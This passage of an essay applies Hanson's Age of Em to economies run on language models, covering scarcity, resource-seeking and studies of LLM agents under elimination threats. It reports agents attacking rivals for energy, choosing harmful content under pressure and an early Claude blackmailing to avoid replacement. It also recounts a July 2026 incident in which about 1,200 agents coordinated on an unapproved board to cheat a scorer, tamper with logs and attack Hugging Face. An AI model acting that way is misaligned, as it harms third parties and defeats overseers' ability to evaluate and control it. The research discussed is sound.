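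Such an agent loses \$1 on a bad flip, but its owner may owe the other \$9. Raising the penalty does not help, because the agent cannot lose more than its budget. The owner has to make a safe choice more rewarding instead, which works reliably only if some available action cannot lead to the bad outcome.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also put the coin game to five language models. Three models that reason at length before answering chose gold with three rounds left and silver with ten. Two models without this ability chose silver both times, and so did the first three when prompted to think as little as possible. The researchers do not present this as a statistical result. The prompt also included an instruction to maximise expected returns, so the gold choices are evidence that the models could do the calculation but don't show that they cared about staying in the game.

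### New behaviour or new values?

The bird that gambles when it is short still wants the same thing, which is to survive the night. An agent can be said to choose the action

$$a(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid a, s\,]$$

where $s$ is its circumstances and $U$ is how good it considers an outcome. Poverty changes $s$, and the best action can change with it. The agent's *policy*, meaning how it pursues its goals, has adapted, but its goals are the same. A change in values would be a change in $U$.

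To tell these apart, we can offer a poor agent a choice that its present poverty doesn't affect. Suppose the hungry bird could pick a feeder today for a night next month when it will need only 6 units. It will pick the sure feeder if its goals are unchanged, or the gamble if hunger has given it a liking for gambling. American households faced a similar test when they made choices about tedious work around payday, and their choices gave no sign that their values had changed.

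*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) builds a similar distinction into an artificial agent. The agent lives on a small grid and dies if its food, water or oxygen runs out. It has to go underwater to drink, which uses up oxygen, so which need should come first depends on the state of its body. The agent can put a need first by either treating the signal about that need as more reliable or giving more weight to meeting it. Only the second route changes what it prefers.

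Hanson's shift between farmer and forager values has elements of both a change in policy and a change in what people ultimately want. If farmers obeyed out of fear, as he argues, then obeying less once the fear fades is only a change in policy. But farmers also taught their children that duty and piety were good in themselves, and a person who pursues something for years as a means may come to want it for its own sake. The European surveys suggest that both kinds of change occur, since the effects of hard times faded, as they would if people had only changed policy, while the gaps between generations lasted.

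The structure of a task can explain only why a machine acts differently when it is poor. It might lead a poor machine to gamble, hoard or cut corners, but it gives the machine no reason to treat disobedience as wrong. Engineers could train obedience by rewarding it, but the machine would then learn to obey whether it was rich or poor.

### Resources help with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, whatever their designers had built them to do. Bostrom later developed the same idea. Acquiring resources is an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other aim.

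The core of the argument is simple. Let $A(r)$ be the set of things an agent can do with resources $r$. If the agent can always leave extra resources unused, then having more ($r' > r$) only adds options, so

$$\max_{x \in A(r)} U(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in A(r')} U(x)$$

This holds for any goal $U$, so the agent needs no evolved greed to prefer having more.

More resources don't always help an agent achieve its goal, however. An agent whose only goal is to translate one letter gains nothing from a second data centre. Getting resources also takes effort and may alarm people who could switch the agent off, and large holdings can be hard to guard. How strongly an agent should want more therefore depends on its goal, what it already has, and the effort and risk of getting and keeping more. The argument that agents will seek resources is most convincing for an agent that doesn't have enough to finish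 its task, and such an agent would stop wanting more once it had enough.

The instrumental argument is harder to apply to rank. A unit of electricity runs the same amount of computing whoever owns it, but rank is useful only if others treat high-ranking agents better. On an online marketplace where buyers sort sellers by rating, a seller near the top gets more customers, so any seller with a goal that takes money has a reason to want a high rating. On an exchange where everyone trades anonymously at posted prices, being first among the traders brings no benefit. The argument therefore predicts that an agent will stop competing for rank where rank is no longer useful, and it can't explain why some models gave up points to get ahead of a rival when the lead earned them nothing.

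### Ability does not settle goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In the formula for the agent's choice, intelligence lets the agent predict the results of each action. Someone could replace the goal, $U$, without changing these predictions.

Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is worth wanting and then want it. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, not which goals a particular training method is likely to produce.

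Current models offer modest evidence for this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several companies in games of strategy. The models played competitive games in increasingly similar ways but differed in how much they cooperated. In the last round of a repeated game, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, because nobody can punish it afterwards, and people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated more than half the time. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more with partners who had just betrayed it, which any opponent could exploit. The paper attributes the differences to training. The results show that capable systems can have different dispositions, but because all these models learned from human text, they don't show that a capable system could have any goal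 whatever.

If the thesis is right, designers could decide whether a machine's priorities should depend on its wealth. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) installs such a link on purpose. Its agents have a motivational signal

$$M = \xi_1(1-b) + \xi_2\,\tau$$

which rises as the agent's reserves $b$ run down and as time pressure $\tau$ grows, and which discourages wasteful behaviour. The weights $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the designers' choice. Setting $\xi_1$ to zero would remove the link to reserves, and making it negative would invert it, so that the agent became more extravagant as it got poorer.

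Leaving out the signal would not remove every response to scarcity. An agent that can plan will still conclude that it should be careful, or should gamble, when running out of its budget would end its work. To prevent that, designers would have to change its situation, for example by topping up the budget automatically.

Designers would also have to decide whether a link like the human one is desirable. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments that we should doubt values that natural selection gave us, because selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, whether or not it is right. They compare this to learning that you believe baobab trees grow in Australia only because someone gave you a pill that made you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you would no longer have a reason to hold it. Dale and Saad call these arguments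 extremely controversial, but think designers should take them into account when choosing an AI's values. If the arguments are sound, it would be a mistake to deliberately give an AI any part of the human response to poverty that is only a leftover from our ancestors' problems.

### Language models under threat of elimination

Several recent experiments placed already trained language models in simulated worlds where they could run out of a resource. The models could have learned their behavior from human text or worked it out during the experiment.

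Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Moving used 2 units and standing still used 1. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy. The prompt did not include survival as a goal. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials, and GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared.

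The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The energy and the rules had not changed, so GPT-4o was not responding only to the structure of the task. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so the differences between models are uncertain.

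In a second test, the agents had to fetch treasure. Almost every model always went for it when the path was safe, but four of the eight did so in only a third of trials when a lethal poison zone lay in the way. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a survival instinct, but an agent that expects to die on the way would also expect to fail to collect the treasure.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how poor agents were by changing how much food they needed each turn to stay alive. Each game had sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same supply of food. When the agents needed 2 units, they completed 11 or 12 trades. They completed 29 at 5 units but only 8 at 7 units, because most of them died within 20 turns. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure encourages cooperation, but ran only one game at each level except the lowest, so the peak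 at 5 units may be due to chance.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful controls. Its agents read about a real event, choose a meme and an online community to post it in, and earn points called karma. Some of the memes are harmful, for example because they use slurs or present false claims as fact. Moderators remove 30% of harmful posts, and the agent loses karma when this happens. In the high-pressure version, an agent that doesn't reach a target leaves the simulation. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points.

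To find which part of the pressure mattered, the researchers changed one element at a time for three of the models, keeping the same 33 events and starting position.

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to pursue karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| A higher target, with no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
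| Elimination for missing the target, in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Aggressive wording added to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect. This resembles the energy-budget rule, in which a threshold makes gambling worthwhile, but the models were not making the calculation that rule requires. A harmful post earned about half as much on average as the best harmless one, and its average was lower in all 98 events. Its best result was only slightly better than the harmless post's. The prompt warned that harmful memes might be removed but did not reveal the payoffs, so the models seem to have assumed that offensive content earns well. When the researchers raised the stated chance of removal to 50%, the models did not choose fewer harmful memes.

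The models also chose harmful memes 9.1 points more often when the prompt asked them to advise a client than when they invested on their own account, so self-protection alone doesn't explain their choices. In a tournament where each agent could see the others' scores, agents below the median made harmful choices about as often as agents above it (37.8% and 37.2%). Rank doesn't seem to have affected this choice, as we would expect from the instrumental argument in a game where a higher rank brought no favours.

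*Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports risky behaviour under similar threats in a benchmark of 1,000 cases. But in all these simulations, the pressure ends when the simulation does, and the next agent starts from the same network. Scarcity can leave a lasting drive only if the change it causes persists after the simulation ends.

### What selection among AI systems would need

Training can carry the drive forward if developers reward a model for surviving under scarcity. Selection among systems could also do so, even if no developer wanted the drive. Evolution by selection requires that individuals vary in the trait, that their successors inherit it, and that individuals with the trait leave more successors because of it.

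Suppose one model version in a hundred has a drive to hold on to resources, and that this drive gives it 10% more successors in each generation. If every successor inherits it, the odds of finding the drive grow by a factor of 1.1 each time, and most versions will have it after 49 generations. That is about twelve years if a generation is a new release every three months, and seven weeks if agents copy themselves daily. But if retraining removes the drive from one successor in ten, the factor becomes

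$$1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$$

and the drive slowly disappears.

Models in 2026 differ widely from one another. Even without pressure, the share of harmful memes that Sakib and colleagues recorded ranged from 26% for Gemini 3 Flash to 79% for Gemma3-12B. Copies of one model hardly vary, because they run the same network. In one of Masumori and Ikegami's simulations, agents reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially. But every offspring ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the population could not evolve a new drive, however many agents died. Pasichnyk let offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' scores for traits such as strength and charisma, with random changes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made every decision.

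A new version of a model inherits only partly from earlier ones. Developers reuse data and methods, and sometimes train a new model on an older one's outputs, so a disposition can pass from one version to the next. But they also test each version and change behaviour they dislike, whereas parents can't revise their children's genes in this way.

The third condition is the weakest at present. A model version survives if its developer keeps it and customers pay for it, and neither has much reason to prefer a model that guards its own resources. Such a drive could still spread by accident if it came with something customers want, such as persistence on long tasks. Selection could also work against a response to scarcity. In the tournament, the three agents with the most karma had chosen harmful memes in 22% to 23% of rounds, and the two with the least had done so in about 90%. If karma had decided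 which models continued, the most harmful would have been dropped first, but only because the researchers had made harmful posts a poor way to earn karma.

The third condition would be much easier to meet if AI agents earned money, paid for their own computing and used what was left to start copies of themselves. An agent that saved some of its money would leave several copies, while one that spent its last reserves on a customer's task would leave none. If the copies differed in how much they saved and passed this tendency on, saving would spread among them even if no customer had asked for it.

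## Which Age of Em conclusions hold for an economy run on language models?

In a recorded talk on his book, Hanson began with predictions he called "true for any sort of robot". Every robot mind is a computer file, so its owner can copy it, store it or send it around the world at the speed of light. He then turned to predictions that hold because emulations start out as humans. A language model is also a computer file, so the first group of predictions should apply to it wherever it can do the work. Extending his predictions about the minds of ems to language models requires separate evidence.

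The table sorts ten of the book's predictions by the premise they depend on. Some require only cheap copying and competition. Others assume that an owner can run a mind faster or slower and pay in proportion, or that the worker has human psychology. In several predictions, only one part depends on the worker having a human mind.

| Prediction | Premise it needs | Does it hold for language models? |
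|---|---|---|
| Pay falls to the cost of running a worker | Cheap copying and competition | Yes, as the price of the work |
| The economy doubles every month or so | Cheap copying, and AI that can do nearly every job | Only if machines can do the physical work too |
| Short-lived copies do most tasks | Cheap copying. Human psychology explains why ems accept ending | Yes, and it already happens |
| Firms copy whole teams | Cheap copying. Human psychology explains why teams socialise and retire together | The copying does |
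| Copies of one person form clans | Human psychology, and legal rights | No reason to expect it |
| Faster workers rank higher | Adjustable speed for the difference in pace, human psychology for the status | Only the difference in pace |
| Ems are more religious | Human psychology | No |
| Ems return to farmer values | Human psychology | No, though humans might |
| Ems fear mind theft | Cheap copying for the theft, human psychology for the fear | Theft is a danger, but to the owner |
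| Old workers retire to a slower speed | Adjustable speed, and minds that age as humans do | No reason to expect it |

### Why pay falls to the cost of a copy

Suppose it costs \$2 an hour to run one copy of a worker that drafts contracts, and that the $N$th copy adds

$$v(N) = \frac{100}{\sqrt{N}}$$

dollars of value an hour. The first copy takes the most valuable work and adds \$100. The hundredth adds \$10, because the best work is already taken. Employers gain from another copy as long as it adds more than it costs, so they keep copying until

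$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{N}} = 2, \qquad N = 2{,}500.$$

All the copies are equally good, so no employer has to pay any of them more than the last one adds, which is \$2. If hardware becomes cheaper and a copy costs \$1 an hour, copying continues until $N$ reaches 10,000 and pay falls to \$1. A human who drafts contracts has to accept the same rate. If people need \$10 an hour to live, they can't live on this work once there are more than a hundred copies.

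This calculation doesn't include the worker's wishes, so it applies to both ems and language models. It requires fewer assumptions for models, because their owner can start another copy without anyone's consent, whereas some ems must be willing to work for \$2, as Hanson's contract lawyer was willing to be copied.

Human needs matter only because they add to the cost. If \$2 pays for one hour of running time, the accountant who works ten hours a day but runs for all twenty-four costs \$4.80 per hour of work, and employers would stop at 434 copies. Hanson's example of a way around this is an em plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last twenty years. Each day, once he is rested, a thousand copies split off to do a two-hour job each, and only one continues to the next day. Together they run for 2,022 hours to do 2,000 hours of work, so an hour of plumbing costs about \$2.02,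 and employers would make about 2,450 copies. A model that never rests costs \$2 per hour, so short-lived copies make an em almost as cheap as a worker with no human needs.

The result depends on competition. If only one company had a model that could draft contracts, each extra copy it ran would lower the price it could charge for all the others. The company would profit most by running 625 copies and charging \$4 an hour for each, twice the running cost. A clan with a monopoly on some skill could do the same. Competition from rival models or clans would push the price back toward \$2.

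The \$2 figure also leaves out the cost of training the model, or of scanning and educating the em. That cost adds little to each hour if it is spread over enough copies in enough kinds of work. But if rivals sold their models' work at the running cost, a developer would never recover its training costs, so the price should settle somewhat above the running cost.

### Would the economy double every month?

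Hanson's argument for fast growth uses ordinary economics. Factories can make machines quickly, but many more machines are not much use to the same number of workers. In a simple textbook formula, output is

$$Y = \sqrt{K L}$$

where $K$ is the number of machines and $L$ the number of workers. Doubling the machines alone raises output by about 41%, while doubling the machines and the workers doubles it. Past growth came mainly from better machines, because nobody could double the number of people every fifteen years. If factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines, Hanson thinks the economy could plausibly double every month. A year-long trip to Mars would then take as long as twelve doublings, and he expects little interest in space travel.

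The argument doesn't require workers to be human, but it does require them to do everything that people do. Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, describes a model by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and a co-author that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In their model, output and wages level off even if the supply of AI grows without limit. A formula of a different kind shows how this can happen. Suppose output is

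$$Y = \frac{2}{1/I + 1/P}$$

where $I$ is intelligent work and $P$ is physical work, and both start at 1. Ten times as much intelligent work raises output from 1 to about 1.8, and an unlimited amount raises it only to 2, because the physical work hasn't increased.

Ems would have an advantage in physical work because they would remember how to use their hands, and Hanson expects a minority of them to work in robotic bodies. Language models mostly work on computers, so an economy run on them could grow much more slowly than doubling every month unless robots improved too. People would also still earn wages in jobs that machines couldn't do, contrary to Hanson's prediction that all humans must retire at once.

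### Copies, speed and retirement

Employers can use short-lived copies only if copying is cheap and ems accept being such copies. Hanson compares a spur, a copy that ends after a few hours, to a party guest who has taken a drug and won't remember the evening. The guest could see herself as a new person who is about to die, or as the same person who will forget one evening. Hanson expects most ems to take the second view, whether or not it is philosophically correct, because competition would favour those who do.

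Every new conversation with a language model is already something like a spur, and no one has to persuade the model to accept that it will end. A model can still behave as if it objected. The early version of Claude that used blackmail did so after learning that it was about to be replaced, perhaps because human writing is full of characters who resist their own end. Developers who want workers that are calm about ending would have to train them to accept it, since they can't select people who already feel that way.

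Some less obvious uses of spurs should work for models too. In Hanson's example, a president wants to go to war but can't reveal the reasons. The president and a doubtful citizen each make a copy, and the two copies go into a safe, where the president's copy explains everything. The only information that leaves the safe is one bit, the verdict of the citizen's copy. A company could similarly show its confidential accounts to a copy of a language model that a buyer trusts, let the copy answer yes or no, and then delete it. The mind has to be erasable and the buyer has to trust its judgment, but it doesn't have to be human.

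Hanson's case for copying whole teams only partly holds for AI agents. A firm that has found a productive combination of workers will want more of it, whether they are ems or AI agents with particular instructions and tools. But Hanson also wants to avoid the hurt feelings that come from working with a colleague who has forgotten your conversations, so he proposes copying the whole team and then ending or retiring its members together. AI agents that keep no memory of each other have no friendships to protect, so a firm could replace one without upsetting the rest.

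Some consequences of speed follow from physics alone. People take about a tenth of a second to react, so we can talk to almost anyone on Earth without noticing a delay. An em running 16 times faster could do so only with someone within about 1,000 kilometres. At a thousand times human speed the limit is about 15 kilometres, roughly the size of a city, and at a million times it is 15 metres. Hanson guesses that the typical em would run a thousand times faster than a human. Much faster ems would be cut off from one another, and the jobs of much slower ones would change too soon after they had trained.

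Hanson expects ems to gather into a few speed classes so they can interact, and he expects faster classes to have higher status because they embody more wealth and tend to win arguments. Operators of language models can also trade speed against cost, for example by choosing faster chips. But a model writes each word after the last, so extra hardware can speed it up only so much. Waiting doesn't bore a model, so agents are under less pressure to match each other's pace. Faster agents would get more done, but the wealth invested in their hardware gives other agents no reason to admire them.

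Hanson thinks human minds become fragile as they adapt to their circumstances, much as software does, so an em would have a career of perhaps a century. It could then retire and run at 1% of its working speed for 1% of the cost. A language model doesn't wear out, because ordinary use doesn't change its network. Its developer will eventually replace it with a better one, but storing the file costs very little, and somebody can restart the model years later exactly as it was.

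Theft of a mind is a danger in both economies. Whoever steals a model's network can run it without paying for its training, so developers have reason to guard it. An em would also fear what might happen to its stolen copy. Hanson nevertheless expects some ems to offer free copies of themselves to anyone. Several developers already release models this way, though the model has no part in the decision.

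### A message board in July 2026

The best recent evidence on whether AI agents would form anything like Hanson's copy clans comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept it apart from the others. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August, after two of its researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

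Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days working together on ways to trick the software that scored their answers into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

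This is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers without anyone telling them to. They pooled discoveries and kept a joint project going for days, which is much of what Hanson expects from a well-run em team. It is much weaker evidence that they acted like a clan, because they all faced the same evaluation and so had the same use for the same information. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the scorer worked, which was useful to every agent.

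Biologists write the condition for helping a relative as

$$r\,b > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ is the cost to the helper and $r$ measures how closely they are related. Posting a message costs an agent almost nothing and may bring a useful reply, so it can pay to post even among strangers. A test of kinship would have to make helping expensive. Researchers could let an agent give up part of its own score to help another, and vary whether the other was a copy of the same model or an equally useful model from a different company. If agents gave up more for their copies, that would be a sign of something like a clan. It would also support Shulman's forecast of copies that sacrifice themselves for the group.

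One agent's behaviour suggests that shared training doesn't guarantee solidarity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that the agent concluded another agent was probably uploading harmful datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious and decided not to take part.

These numbers aren't evidence of rank either. Some agents may have contributed more, and others may have followed their suggestions, but people follow a stranger's directions without looking up to him. It would be evidence of rank if agents deferred to a leader whose advice was no better than anyone else's, or competed for a prominent place on the board when it brought them no extra help.

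The agents' own explanations can't settle what motivated them. According to noze, the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the written record is not fully reliable. METR had earlier called for investigations of such incidents. Its central questions included what "motives" lay behind them and how training had produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the August report also criticised OpenAI for placing very restrictive terms on the investigators' access.

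A clan in Hanson's forecast would also have been liable for its members' break-in and would have had a reputation to protect, so it might have stopped the attack itself. The agents in July had no clan, so it fell to OpenAI to stop them and answer for what they did.

### What Hanson says about language models

Hanson has not tried to analyse language models as he did ems. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Robin Hanson*, about ten years after the book, he said that AI is hard to analyse mainly because so many kinds are possible. Even with today's language models, "there's still a vast space of what they could become". He considers emulations much easier to predict because they have human brains. By this reasoning, the lower rows of the table apply only to ems. Caplan, who expected owners to copy robot-like people, wrote on Econlib that it was silly even to discuss how religious ems would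 be.

Hanson still takes ems seriously. He compared them with language models on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in February 2024, and was still giving talks under the book's title in 2026. In the Info-Tech interview he said there was still a substantial chance that the first human-level AI would be an emulation. But he also said he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future in his book "will be put off for longer than I had hoped", because of how cultures now evolve. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and selection could remove the ones that worked badly. Today it has a few very large ones, so he thinks this process has broken down and expects our civilisation to peak and then decline.

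Hanson's view that ems could work beside other software depends on AI arriving gradually. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he considers it crazy to expect one team to invent general AI in a single leap, because past innovations in computer science have been much smaller. Without such a leap, other software would still leave plenty of tasks for ems. This argument concerns how evenly AI improves across jobs, so rapid but uneven progress in language models doesn't refute it. Models that do the same work equally well for less money would threaten it, since by the wage calculation an em costing \$4.80 per hour of work can't keep a job that a model does for \$2.

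In Info-Tech Research Group's interview, Hanson also argues that sharing our law, finance and governance should stop AIs of any kind from seizing human property. He says we don't kill retired people and take their savings partly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and the same worry should restrain AIs. But it can only restrain AIs that have property of their own to lose.

### Who receives the income?

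Property law generally allows people and organisations such as companies to own things, but not AI systems, which are themselves property. An AI agent can control money, for example if its owner gives it access to an account, but the money still belongs to the owner. Legislatures could let AI systems own property, as they once did for companies. Until they do, Hanson's argument about seizing property applies to the humans who own AI systems, and other humans depend on those owners to keep their systems under control.

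At one of Hanson's talks, someone asked what would change if humans owned all ems as intellectual property and some technology prevented the ems from revolting. Language models are in nearly this position. Hanson answered that most things would stay the same, because slaves are most valuable when wages are high, and owning a worker saves almost nothing when wages are at subsistence. A commenter on his review of slavery also made this last point. Hanson added that scanning would probably destroy the brain at first, so the first ems would be volunteers, who would at least have to expect freedom.

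He seems to be right about production. In the contract-drafting example, 2,500 copies cost \$5,000 an hour to run and produce about \$10,000 of value. The remaining \$5,000 goes to employers and to customers who pay lower prices, whether the copies are free ems, enslaved ems or models. If the copies earned \$4 an hour because one company had a monopoly, their owner would make an extra \$1,250 an hour from 625 copies, so it would matter who owned them. His point about volunteers doesn't apply to a language model, because nobody exists before training who could agree to it.

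The two economies differ in spending. A free em spends its \$2 on running time, and at exact subsistence the money goes to the same hardware and energy companies that a model's owner would pay. But any surplus changes this. If 2,500 ems each earned \$2.10 an hour, together they would have \$250 an hour to spend as they liked, perhaps on music, a church or saving for a slow retirement. They could also refuse a job, or vote. A model's owner keeps any surplus, so the model has no budget through which any preferences of its own could affect spending.

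So in an economy run on language models, human values still determine what wealth is used for. This changes one of Hanson's predictions. He said that ems, like other robots, would be less eager to protect nature, because they are made in factories from mined materials and could survive without nature. A language model doesn't need nature either, but its owners do, and they decide what it works on.

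The link between wealth and values would then apply to the humans, and it could change their values in different directions. Hanson expects people to become rich quickly if the economy doubles every month, because they start out owning all the capital. He predicts that humans would continue their drift toward forager values while ems returned to farmer values. He also warns that people who own little besides their ability to work would run out of money and starve unless they had arranged insurance or some way of sharing beforehand. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he compared this to landowners who kept their rural land during the Industrial Revolution and never bought into the factories.

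If the human evidence is a guide, people replaced by language models would value order and security more and would favour redistribution. The change would probably be clearest in those who grew up without security, so it could take a generation to appear, and a generous welfare system might prevent it. Some of what Hanson calls farmer values could therefore return, but among these people rather than among the models.

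The models would behave as their designers and customers wanted, as far as training could achieve it. Hanson expected ems to be religious because he thought religious people were productive and the poor needed social pressure. Those reasons don't apply to a model, because a developer can train for productivity directly and the model has no forager instincts to overcome. A language model might still be religious if its customers were. An assistant built for a monastery, for example, would probably sound devout however much it cost to run.
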